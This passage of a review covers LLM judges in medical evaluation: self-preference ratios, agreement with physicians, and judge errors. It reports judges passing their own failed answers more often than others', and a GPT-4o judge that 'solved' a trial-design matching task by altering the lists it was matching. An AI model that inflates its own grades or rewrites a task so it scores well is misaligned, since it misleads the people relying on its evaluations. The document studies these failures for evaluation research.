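Before the correction, judges rated themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges rated them. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher. The training rewards agreement with the other judges, so the narrower range is weaker evidence of reduced self-preference than it seems. The higher correlation with human ratings is more convincing, though it covers only ten models.

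The plain average of the ten judges did even better, at 0.89, so UDA is useful mainly when running the whole panel each time is too expensive. Zhang and colleagues also note that the correction can make an unusually good judge slightly worse, because it pulls that judge towards the others.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges' ratings agreed with one another even more but matched human ratings less well than uncorrected ratings did. The researchers call this a "false consensus". Similarity to the judge's own answer apparently helps the network identify which verdicts to discount.

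UDA, like voting, does not remove a bias that most judges share. Suppose three judges misjudge a model's rating by +60, +30 and −30 points, an average of +20. Moving each judge halfway towards the average changes the errors to +40, +25 and −5. The judges now agree more closely and their errors are smaller in total, but the average is still 20 points too high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges prefer long answers, for example, the correction may teach the others to prefer them too.

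## Self-preference in medical evaluation

*MeditronFO* (2026) notes that the standard judge for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical chat, is OpenAI's own GPT-4.1. If judges favour models from their own family, this could give OpenAI's models an advantage. Pombal and colleagues tested rubric-based judges for this kind of bias, using 12 models from five families, most of them from 2025. GPT-4.1 was not included. Each model wrote answers and judged the answers of all 12.

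### The HSPP ratio

Pombal and colleagues look only at criteria that an answer fails, and count how often the judge marks them as met anyway. They then compare the judge's own answers with those of models from other families:

HSPP ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 6% of the criteria that its own answers fail and 4% of those that unrelated models' answers fail. The ratio is 6/4 = 1.5. General leniency cancels out, so a judge that wrongly passes 40% of failed criteria, regardless of which model wrote the answer, has a ratio of 1. The ratio does not measure how common the errors are, since error rates of 60% and 40% also give 1.5.

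An answer fails a negative criterion, such as "recommends ibuprofen without a warning", if it does what the criterion describes. A judge that misses the error wrongly passes the answer.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues first used tasks where a program supplies the correct verdict. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they treated each of 5,685 software tests as a criterion and asked the judges whether a program would pass it. GPT-5 wrongly judged that its own programs would pass 128 of the 337 tests they had failed (38.0%). It made the same error on an average of only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs had failed, a ratio of 20.15. The ratio was 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, and 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1.

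A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how many correct verdicts the 12 judges gave on them and recalculated the ratio within each group. In the four groups they report for the strongest models, GPT-5's ratio was 13.74, 14.66, 7.36 and 0, from the hardest programs to the easiest. They also compared GPT-5's programs with those of one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's.

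The ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18 when five judges, one from each family, decided by majority vote. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so the remaining 4.18 probably reflects mistakes that most judges find hard to spot. Dividing 20.15 by 4.18 leaves a roughly fivefold preference by GPT-5 for its own programs.

The same comparison suggests that a judge can favor its own output even when its ratio is near 1. Gemma 3 27B had a ratio of 1.03, but the panel's ratio for Gemma's programs was only 0.41. The panel apparently found Gemma's mistakes easier to spot than other models' mistakes, yet Gemma passed both about equally often.

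Even a fivefold preference may not come from authorship. A model that misreads a problem writes a wrong program, and may then approve it because of the same misreading. One bug can also make a program fail many tests. The published confidence intervals were calculated as if every test were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

The results were much weaker on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it had failed only 32 instructions and wrongly passed seven of them when judging its own answers, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.48 to 2.53). The panel lowered the ratio to 1.10, but the change was not significant. Pombal and colleagues also compared formats for the open models on IFEval and found that self-preference was about as strong with yes/no criteria as with direct scoring, and clearly stronger in pairwise comparison.

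More reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate at three fixed levels of reasoning effort than at its default setting (92% against 84%), but its self-preference ratio was also higher (about 1.6 against 0.98). The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that reasoning makes self-preference worse.

### HealthBench

No program can check whether a medical answer meets a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly". Pombal and colleagues therefore used the majority vote of five models as the correct verdict, without any verdicts from physicians. The models, one from each family, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen 3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B.

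The last column of the table shows how many extra points a judge gave itself on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for its general strictness. If a judge scores the 12 models an average of 2 points lower than the vote does, but scores itself 3 points higher, it gives itself 5 extra points.

| Judge | Own failed criteria passed | Unrelated models' failed criteria passed | HSPP ratio | Extra points for itself |
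|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.0% | 34.5% | 1.10 | −1.08 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 | −1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.0% | 31.1% | 0.80 | +2.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −0.19 |

Six of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1, and four, including both Llama models, had ratios significantly below 1. After the adjustment for strictness, five of the 12 gave themselves fewer points than the vote did, although Pombal and colleagues see a clear pattern of judges overrating themselves. That pattern is mainly due to GPT-5 and Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5's bonus of over 4 points could change the order of the best models. Gemma's bonus of nearly 11 points matters less in practice, because a judge that marks about half of all failed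 criteria as passed is of little use.

The ratio counts criteria that GPT-5 wrongly passed. It wrongly passed 998 on its own answers and an average of about 1,075 on each unrelated model's answers, so the share was higher for its own answers only because they failed far fewer criteria. Unless the weights of the criteria distort the comparison, most of GPT-5's bonus must come from cases where it failed criteria that the vote had passed, which it did more often for other models' answers than for its own. This could be self-preference, or GPT-5's answers may meet the criteria more explicitly and so give a strict judge less reason to reject them.

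Comparing models of similar quality changed several judges' ratios. GPT-5's fell from 1.54 to 1.38 and Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, while Gemma 3 4B's rose to 1.35 and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose to 1.13. GPT-5's preference therefore looks fairly robust, but conclusions about judges with ratios close to 1 depend on the comparison group.

Across all 12 judges, the ratio was 0.96 for a judge's shortest answers and 1.10 for its longest. Pombal and colleagues also tested whether the nine open models recognised their own answers. The ratio was 1.01 when a judge recognised an answer as its own and 0.78 when it did not. The difference was larger for code, where the ratios were 1.88 and 0.72.

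The vote is the weakest part of the HealthBench analysis. If GPT-5 is right about a medical fact and most of the voting models are wrong, its correct verdict counts as an error. Leaving a judge's own family out of the vote raised the ratio to 1.67 for GPT-5 and from 1.00 to 1.26 for GPT-oss-120B. Pombal and colleagues conclude that their main figures are conservative, but this check does not show whether GPT-5 or the vote was right when they disagreed.

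On a separate HealthBench test set, five large judges, including GPT-5, had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.61 to 0.68 when compared with physicians' verdicts. According to *MeditronFO*, physicians score 0.672 when compared with one another. The judges therefore agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but this leaves plenty of room for errors that favour particular models.

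### Criteria that invite self-preference

To find out which criteria are most affected, Pombal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 211,872 verdicts on failed criteria from 400 HealthBench conversations. The model estimates how much each kind of criterion raises the odds of a wrong pass for the judge's own answers, compared with other answers.

| Kind of criterion | Additional factor for own answers | 95% interval |
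|---|---|---|
| Communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative criteria | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

Suppose authorship doesn't affect how a judge grades an ordinary criterion. Suppose also that when another model's answer fails a criterion about emergency referrals, the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. With a factor of 2.2, the chance would be about 10% for the judge's own answer. This could matter clinically, because the judge might miss that its own answer failed to send a patient to hospital.

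The interval for communication is so wide that the true factor could be anywhere from slight to very large. Pombal and colleagues highlight negative criteria, but the factor for those is small. They also describe criteria about accuracy as less affected, although in their model accuracy did not differ reliably from other dimensions, such as completeness.

The five-family panel could not be tested on HealthBench, because its vote served as the reference. On IFEval, leaving out criteria on which the judges often disagreed also reduced self-preference. In medicine, doing this could remove the difficult criteria that matter most.

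### Judges and physicians on clinical reasoning

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, had physicians' scores to compare the judges with. They collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given in seven studies. The 5,250 scored responses came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Eight language models then scored the responses with the original rubrics on five tasks:

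- **Published cases:** listing possible diagnoses for difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.
- **Diagnostic reasoning:** weighing the evidence for and against several diagnoses, on a 19-point rubric.
- **Management:** deciding on tests and treatment.
- **Consultation notes:** summarising a case and explaining the likely diagnosis.
- **Emergency cases:** listing possible diagnoses for real patients at a Boston hospital.

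The table shows how often the scores differed from the physicians' by at most one point on the 0–5 scale for published and emergency cases, and by at most 10% of the maximum score elsewhere. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to create PrecepTron.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron | Two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 82% | 92% | 92% |
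| Diagnostic reasoning | 28% | 68% | 30% | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Management | 84% | 80% | 71% | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Emergency cases | 91% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

No judge agreed with the physicians as closely as the physicians agreed with one another on every task. Claude and GPT-5 did worst on diagnostic reasoning because they were too strict. Claude awarded an average of 57% of the available points and GPT-5 awarded 59%, while physicians awarded 74%. On the emergency cases, however, Claude was slightly more generous than the physicians.

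For the self-preference test, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new answers for every task except the emergency cases, whose patient data could not leave the hospital. Each model then scored all the answers. Buckley and colleagues compared the average scores and found no systematic self-preference.

Physicians did not score these new answers, so the finding depends on comparing each judge with the other two, and one of the four tasks had only six cases. A comparison of averages can also miss a preference that affects only failed criteria. Suppose answers fail 20% of their criteria, and a judge wrongly passes 6% of the failed criteria in its own answers but 4% of those in other models' answers. Its HSPP ratio is 1.5, but the extra passes raise its average score by only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points out of 100.

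### Bringing a judge closer to physicians

Buckley and colleagues created PrecepTron using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They needed physicians' scores for only 2 to 46 cases per task. Agreement rose on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The largest gain, on diagnostic reasoning, came from 93 scored responses to two cases.

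Most of the physicians' scores were high, so a model could do well by nearly always predicting a high score. Buckley and colleagues therefore repeated the rarer low and middle scores in the training data. Without this step, agreement on the consultation notes was similar, but weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.51 instead of 0.72.

Changing only the prompt was less reliable than fine-tuning. Adding five scored examples lowered Qwen3-32B's agreement on the consultation notes from 76% to 67%. GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, lowered agreement on management from 72% to 63%. Fine-tuning also lowered kappa for the emergency cases, from 0.68 to 0.60.

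PrecepTron also learns the preferences of the physicians who supplied the scores. Buckley and colleagues checked whether it had learned to reward the style of AI-written answers by retraining it for diagnostic reasoning on clinicians' answers alone, and found no sign that it had. They did not report whether it favours answers from Qwen models.

### Short answers to German exam questions

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference on answers with almost no style. Five models filled the gap in 3,800 sentences from flashcards for medical students, such as "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is ___". Nine judges, including the five models, saw the flashcard's answer and marked each model's answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained.

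Ten physicians rated the same answers as the model judges. All ten rated the answers to a core set of 200 questions, and two rated each of the other answers, with a third opinion when they disagreed. On the core set, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict (kappa 0.694) almost as closely as a typical physician agreed with the majority of the other nine (kappa 0.709).

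Philipp and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing how often a judge marked its own answers correct with how often judges from other model families marked those answers correct. Four of the five models marked their own answers correct more often than the outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, did so less often, by 4.4 points. In five of six comparisons, judges also marked answers from another model in their own family correct more often than outside judges did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

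Unlike the HSPP ratio, this measure does not remove general leniency. A judge that marks 10% more of everyone's answers as correct would appear to favour itself by 10 points. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*. Their judges rated answers from their own model families higher than physicians did, but also overrated answers from other models.

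If the German results do reflect self-preference, the models' factual errors are a more likely cause than their writing style. A model that mistakes a wrong term for the correct one will write it and then accept it when judging. Style is an unlikely cause because the answers were single words or short terms.

A judge can abstain when it can't determine whether an answer is right, but most judges almost never did. Physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and the two that agreed best with physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The other two, both small models, abstained on 4% to 6% of answers, but not noticeably more often on hard questions. If physicians checked only the answers on which a judge abstained, they would therefore miss most of the judges'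 mistakes.

### Why the results differ

Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions from practising US physicians and found self-preference in all eight of their judges. The table compares their study with the other three.

| Study | The judge's task | Standard of comparison | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues | Yes/no verdicts on criteria | Majority vote of five models | HSPP ratios from 0.71 to 1.54 |
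| Buckley and colleagues | Scores on physicians' rubrics | Scores from two other judges | None that was systematic |
| Philipp and colleagues | Correct, incorrect or abstain | Judges from other families | −4.4 to +16.3 percentage points |
| Ansari and colleagues | Ranking eight answers | Seven other judges | +0.3 to +2.9 places |

The choice of models cannot explain all the differences. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-5 had the highest ratio on HealthBench, and Ansari and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its own answers 0.68 places too high.

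The same judge can seem to favor its own answers when it ranks them but not when it scores them. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra probably gives every model low scores, which does not affect a ranking. When the same eight models judged simulated consultations with patients, the average self-preference was about 0.6 places, half as much as for the physicians' questions. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt hardly changed the result for the physicians' questions.

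Judges may also interpret the same criteria differently. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o score answers about 40 vascular cases. Claude gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 431 of 480 points, and GPT-4o gave it 273. Some of Gemini's answers addressed the wrong case. Claude gave these partial credit for sound reasoning, while GPT-4o gave them almost none. If Claude and Gemini had the same developer, this difference would have looked like family preference. Each judge scored the other's answers higher than its own.

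Some medical studies measure a preference for AI-written over human-written text, rather than a judge's preference for its own output. *The Unreliable Judges*, a 2026 comparison of six models with 71 human experts, calls this self-preference too. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, report a similar bias for German discharge summaries. When they swapped the order of a human's and a model's summary, one judge switched to the model's summary on 32% of items and to the human's on 2%. However, a judge that favours whichever summary comes first could produce the same pattern.

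None of the four studies in the table measured self-preference against physicians' verdicts on the same answers. The evaluator-quality baseline of Roytburg and colleagues requires testing whether judges accept their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers to the same question. None of the studies by Buckley, Philipp, Ansari and their colleagues did this. The German data would allow both analyses because they contain five models' answers to each question, the physicians' verdicts and the judges' verdicts. One could take the questions that several models got wrong and count whose wrong answers each judge accepted.

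## Agreement with clinicians and hallucination by medical judges

OpenAI's models are by far the most common judges in medicine. Li and colleagues found them in 90 of the 134 healthcare studies they reviewed, compared with 35 for Google's models, 27 for Anthropic's and 25 for Meta's. GPT-4o alone appeared in 34. The review covers studies up to February 2026, so most of its results come from models that their developers have since replaced.

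Li and colleagues compare the judges with human experts on three measures:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

At most 36 of the 134 studies contribute to these ranges. Judges generally did better on narrow tasks with clear criteria. When they checked 13,290 individual statements in accounts of hospital stays, they agreed with experts on 89%, but agreement on mental health counselling was only 73%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored summaries of clinical documents about as reliably as expert reviewers and took 22 seconds instead of ten minutes, according to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025).

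### Why the figures cannot be pooled

Li and colleagues do not combine these results into one estimate, because the measures capture different things and the studies differ in task, judge and rubric. With two equally common verdicts, the median kappa of 0.78 would require 89% agreement, but the median agreement is only 83%. The studies that report kappa therefore probably differ from those that report agreement in their tasks, judges or number of possible verdicts.

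Percent agreement also depends on how many labels there are and how common each one is. The lowest figure, 66%, comes from a task in which GPT-5.2 labeled medical concepts as correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. If all four labels were equally common, guessing would give 25% agreement, and 66% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.55. But if the judge and the expert each called 90% of answers safe, the median figure of 83% would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.06.

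The choice of human standard matters just as much. In one reviewed study, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first standard is easy to meet because, with yes/no labels, whenever two experts disagree, any verdict matches at least one of them.

Some studies also count near misses as agreement. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that talk to patients, counts two scores as agreeing if they differ by no more than one level. By this definition, a panel of judges agreed with clinicians on 93% of scores for conversational quality and 79% for clinical safety, the lowest of six dimensions. On a five-point scale, a judge that always answered 4 would agree with every score except 1 and 2, which matter most for safety. Even by this lenient definition, clinicians agreed with one another only 63% of the time on clinical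 helpfulness, and with the panel 80% of the time.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues tested judges including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on French medical questions, and found that their verdicts were affected by which model had written the answers. A judge's agreement with clinicians may therefore vary even on the same task.

### A label the judges never used

LLM judges can agree closely with clinicians on the main question and still make a systematic error on a related one. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests whether models give in to simulated emergency patients who press for care they should not receive. Two physicians and a panel of three LLM judges labelled 95 conversations. On whether the model gave in, the panel's kappa was 0.96 with one physician and 0.94 with the other, about the same as the kappa between the two physicians.

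One physician also labelled 5 conversations as cases where the model avoided the question, and the other labelled 10. The panel never used this label. It labelled 53 conversations as appropriate refusals, while the physicians labelled 47 and 42, so it probably mistook evasion for appropriate refusal. An evaluation based on the panel would not have shown that some models leave patients without a clear answer.

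### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can also reach the same verdict as a clinician for different reasons. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, studied this with chatbot answers that may leave out something a patient needs to know. Omissions are hard to spot because nothing in the text looks wrong. The judges were GPT-5 Mini, Llama-3.3-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has additional biomedical training. They used a three-level scale, a five-level scale based on potential harm, or a checklist for each question.

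The answers came from two datasets:

- **MedExpert:** Clinicians wrote 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and five models answered them. Clinicians then listed what each of the 540 answers left out and how harmful each omission was. By their ratings, 34% of the answers were incomplete.
- **HealthBench:** DeLucia and colleagues selected 1,281 conversations with criteria written by clinicians. GPT-4.1 checked which criteria each answer met, and answers that met fewer than 75% counted as incomplete. This applied to 77% of them.

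The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen incomplete answer a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. To find 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

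These ranges leave out the checklist results on HealthBench, where the AUC was 0.85 to 0.93. GPT-4.1 had used the same kind of checklist to produce the reference verdicts, so high scores there mainly show that models apply a checklist similarly. The other HealthBench results also depend on GPT-4.1's verdicts. MedExpert is better evidence of agreement with clinicians because clinicians assessed its answers directly. The judges did worse on MedExpert than on HealthBench.

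Precision again depends heavily on how common faulty answers are. The table shows the results for GPT-5 Mini with the five-level scale, the best combination on HealthBench. The share of complete answers that were flagged is calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Incomplete answers flagged (recall) | Complete answers flagged | Precision | Precision if it flagged every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
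| HealthBench | 68% | about 37% | 86% | 77% |
| MedExpert | 93% | about 89% | 35% | 34% |

On MedExpert, the judge found nearly all incomplete answers only because it flagged almost everything.

DeLucia and colleagues also added examples graded by clinicians to the prompt. With the three-level scale, this raised the share of incomplete HealthBench answers that Llama flagged from 4% to 47%. They conclude that examples make judges flag more answers without making them better at telling good answers from bad ones. GPT-5 Mini's result fits this, as its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58 with this scale. But Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, so the examples may have helped a judge that had previously passed nearly everything.

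DeLucia and colleagues compared the reasons given in 8,725 cases where the judge and the clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete. The judge named the same main omission as the clinician in only 24.6% of these cases. The reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For example, both rejected an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician because it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, and the judge because it lacked advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A program that revised the answer based on the judge's reasons would have left out the warning that the clinician considered necessary.

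In 50% to 81% of the judges' false alarms, depending on the scoring method, information was missing but the clinician considered the gap unimportant, so the judges had not strictly invented a fault. When the judges passed incomplete answers, 49% to 77% of their explanations made no reference to the omission.

GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the judges' reasons matched the clinicians', using examples from two of the researchers as a guide, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A long medical answer can also have several real gaps, and two clinicians might not name the same one. Without a figure for how often clinicians' reasons match each other, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from errors by the judges.

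### Agreement on some criteria only

Judges can agree well with clinicians on one criterion and badly on another. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2025), in *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five LLM judges and six clinicians score answers written by people and by AI models to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of the 11 criteria.

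Combining the judges into panels added only one more criterion. GPT-5 was consistently too critical and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient. A panel should partly balance these out, so differences in strictness were probably not the main problem. The judges did considerably worse on Kinyarwanda text than on English. Williams and colleagues also describe clinicians' ratings as highly inconsistent, so a judge that doesn't match them isn't always wrong.

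In *AI Consilium*, a benchmark of medical second opinions, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) conclude from this and similar work that researchers should check a judge against physicians separately on every criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, shows why. A panel of three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, almost the same as its best member alone (0.75), but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral".

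The judges on a panel can also all be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examines whether models respond appropriately when they lack the information to give a firm answer. The stricter clinician accepted 52% of 50 responses, while four LLM judges each accepted between 66% and 84%. Adding judges did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians', partly because tied votes counted as passes. Requiring a unanimous vote appeared to work better, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

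Other evidence is more favourable to LLM judges. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels and a panel of LLM judges scored the same 300 diagnoses, and a second group of experts rescored 30 of the cases. The LLM panel's scores were closer to the original experts' scores than the second group's were, and the LLM panel made fewer severe errors. The second group's agreement with the original experts is uncertain because it rescored only 30 cases. Still, part of the disagreement between LLM judges and clinicians reflects disagreement among clinicians.

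### Four cases of clinical judging errors

Li and colleagues also cite studies in which medical judges misread the task, the text or the medical facts. In one, Curran, Neehal and colleagues (2024) tested a judge based on GPT-4o on a benchmark for clinical trial design. This was probably *CTBench* (2024), in which a model suggests what researchers should record about patients at the start of a trial, and a judge matches these suggestions with what the real trial recorded. According to Li and colleagues, the GPT-4o judge "solved" such tasks by changing the matching problem, but they do not report how often this happened.

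Suppose a real trial recorded age, sex, body mass index and smoking, and the model suggests age, sex and blood pressure. Two of the four real items match, so the score is 50%. If the judge replaces smoking with blood pressure in the trial's list, three of the four match and the score rises to 75%. A program can catch this kind of hallucination without medical knowledge by checking that the judge's output contains every item on the original lists exactly once and nothing else.

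False statements in clinical summaries are harder to catch. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) had six open models each summarise 30 patient records for radiologists, producing 180 summaries. Going by the experts' average scores, about 50 contained a hallucination. The model judges were Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B, which are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so patient data need not leave the building.

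In the study, experts found hallucinations in nine of the 30 summaries by Qwen3-32B, and each judge identified only two of the nine, a recall of 22%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 60%. In the wider set of summaries, the judge missed a patient's temperature given as 39.0 °C instead of 36.6 °C, an error that turned a normal reading into a high fever. It detected an invented history of alcohol abuse and a false claim that an ultrasound had not taken place.

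The judge sometimes noticed an error but lowered the wrong score for it. One summary gave a patient's age as unknown although the record gave it as 77. The judge pointed this out but lowered the score for grammar and terminology instead of the score for hallucination. The hallucination scores may therefore understate the errors that the judges noticed.

Qwen3-14B also gave high scores to the larger Qwen model's summaries, averaging 5.0 out of 5 for avoiding redundancy, compared with 3.6 from Mistral and 3.2 from the experts. Vasilev and colleagues see this as a bias towards related models, but the scores for one generator cannot rule out that Qwen3-14B scores all summaries too highly. Larger judges might find more hallucinations, so these results should not be applied to the leading commercial models.

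In diagnosis coding, a judge needs to understand what a diagnosis means in the patient's history. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) used LLM judges to evaluate models that predict codes from ICD-10-CM, the US system for classifying diagnoses. In their review, Li and colleagues report that the judges confused chronic diagnoses with newly inferred ones, mishandled past conditions and misread terms in the prompt. These errors made the coding models look more accurate than they were, but the review does not give the size of the effect.

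For example, a patient treated successfully for breast cancer ten years ago should receive a code for a history of breast cancer, not one for active cancer. A judge may accept the code for active cancer because "breast cancer" appears in both the record and the code description, in which case its verdict rests on the false premise that the patient still has cancer.

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI aid for choosing antidepressants on simulated patients. According to Li and colleagues, the judge Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked unaltered medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the concepts had been deliberately altered. A judge that does well on ordinary cases may therefore do badly on the unusual ones that a safety test is meant to cover.

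Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on the judge's accuracy, so the drop in kappa does not show how much worse the judge became. A judge that correctly classifies 90% of valid concepts and 90% of invalid ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the concepts are invalid, but only 0.24 if 2% are. Separate error rates for valid and invalid concepts would show whether the judge itself did worse.

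### What recall and false alarms mean for 1,000 notes

When a judge misses an error, an unsafe text can reach a patient or a medical record. Invented errors waste the time of clinicians who check them, and unchecked ones lower the scores of sound answers. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 AI-written notes, 50 of them unsafe. Clinicians read only the notes the judge flags and spend ten minutes on each. The table compares three hypothetical judges. The false-alarm rate is the share of the 950 sound notes the judge flags.

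| | Lenient judge | Moderate judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 40% | 80% | 96% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| Unsafe notes caught | 20 | 40 | 48 |
| Unsafe notes missed | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Sound notes flagged | 19 | 76 | 285 |
| Clinicians' reading time | 6.5 hours | 19.3 hours | 55.5 hours |
| Agreement with the correct labels | 95.1% | 91.4% | 71.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

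The lenient judge has the highest agreement but misses the most unsafe notes. Kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it is almost the same for the lenient and moderate judges even though the lenient one misses three times as many unsafe notes. Agreement and kappa both count a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine.

Reading all 1,000 notes would take about 167 hours, so even the strict judge saves two thirds of the work. Replacing the lenient judge with the moderate one catches 20 more unsafe notes and adds 12.8 hours of reading, or about 39 minutes for each extra unsafe note caught. Replacing the moderate judge with the strict one catches eight more, but each takes about four and a half hours of extra reading. That much reading may be reasonable if the notes could contain a dangerous drug combination, but not if the typical error is a missing follow-up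 date.

These numbers assume that clinicians read each flagged note in full. If they check only the fault the judge names, they may clear an unsafe note because the judge flagged it for the wrong reason. In DeLucia and colleagues' data, when the judge and the clinician both gave the verdict "incomplete", their reasons had nothing in common 30% of the time. If the same were true of the 40 unsafe notes the moderate judge catches, clinicians could wrongly clear 12 of them, raising the number of missed notes from 10 to 22.

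In a benchmark, usually nobody rereads the flagged notes, and the number of flags becomes the result. The moderate judge would report that 11.6% of the notes are unsafe, more than twice the true 5%. The lenient judge would report 3.9%, which is closer to the true rate partly because its 19 false alarms offset some of the 30 unsafe notes it misses. A judge can also rank the safer of two models lower if it raises more false alarms on that model's notes, perhaps because they are shorter and seem incomplete.

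## Medical judges built by prompting and fine-tuning

Most people who build a medical judge only write a prompt. Of the 134 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 132 used prompt engineering, 10 fine-tuned the judge and 5 trained a small judge to copy a stronger one. A prompt is quick to change and needs no training data. Fine-tuning takes more work, but it can bring the judgments of a model that runs on a hospital's own computers closer to those of physicians.

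### More detailed instructions

*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) tested whether a more detailed prompt brings GPT-4's judgements closer to those of medical experts. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 summarised patients' questions, medical answers and doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4 compared the two summaries of each text in both orders, with the models' names hidden. Four experts compared the same 246 pairs. Both GPT-4 and the experts could call a tie.

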